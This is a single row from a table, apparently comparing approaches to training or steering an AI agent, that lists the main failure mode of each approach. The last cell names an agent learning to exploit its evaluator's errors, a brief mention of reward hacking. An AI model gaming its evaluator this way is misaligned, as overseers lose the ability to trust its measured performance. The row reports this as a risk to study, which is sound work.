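| Main failure mode | No good proposal to choose from, or false rejections of good ones | Errors in the small networks push actions the wrong way | Damage to other skills | The agent learns to exploit the evaluator's errors |
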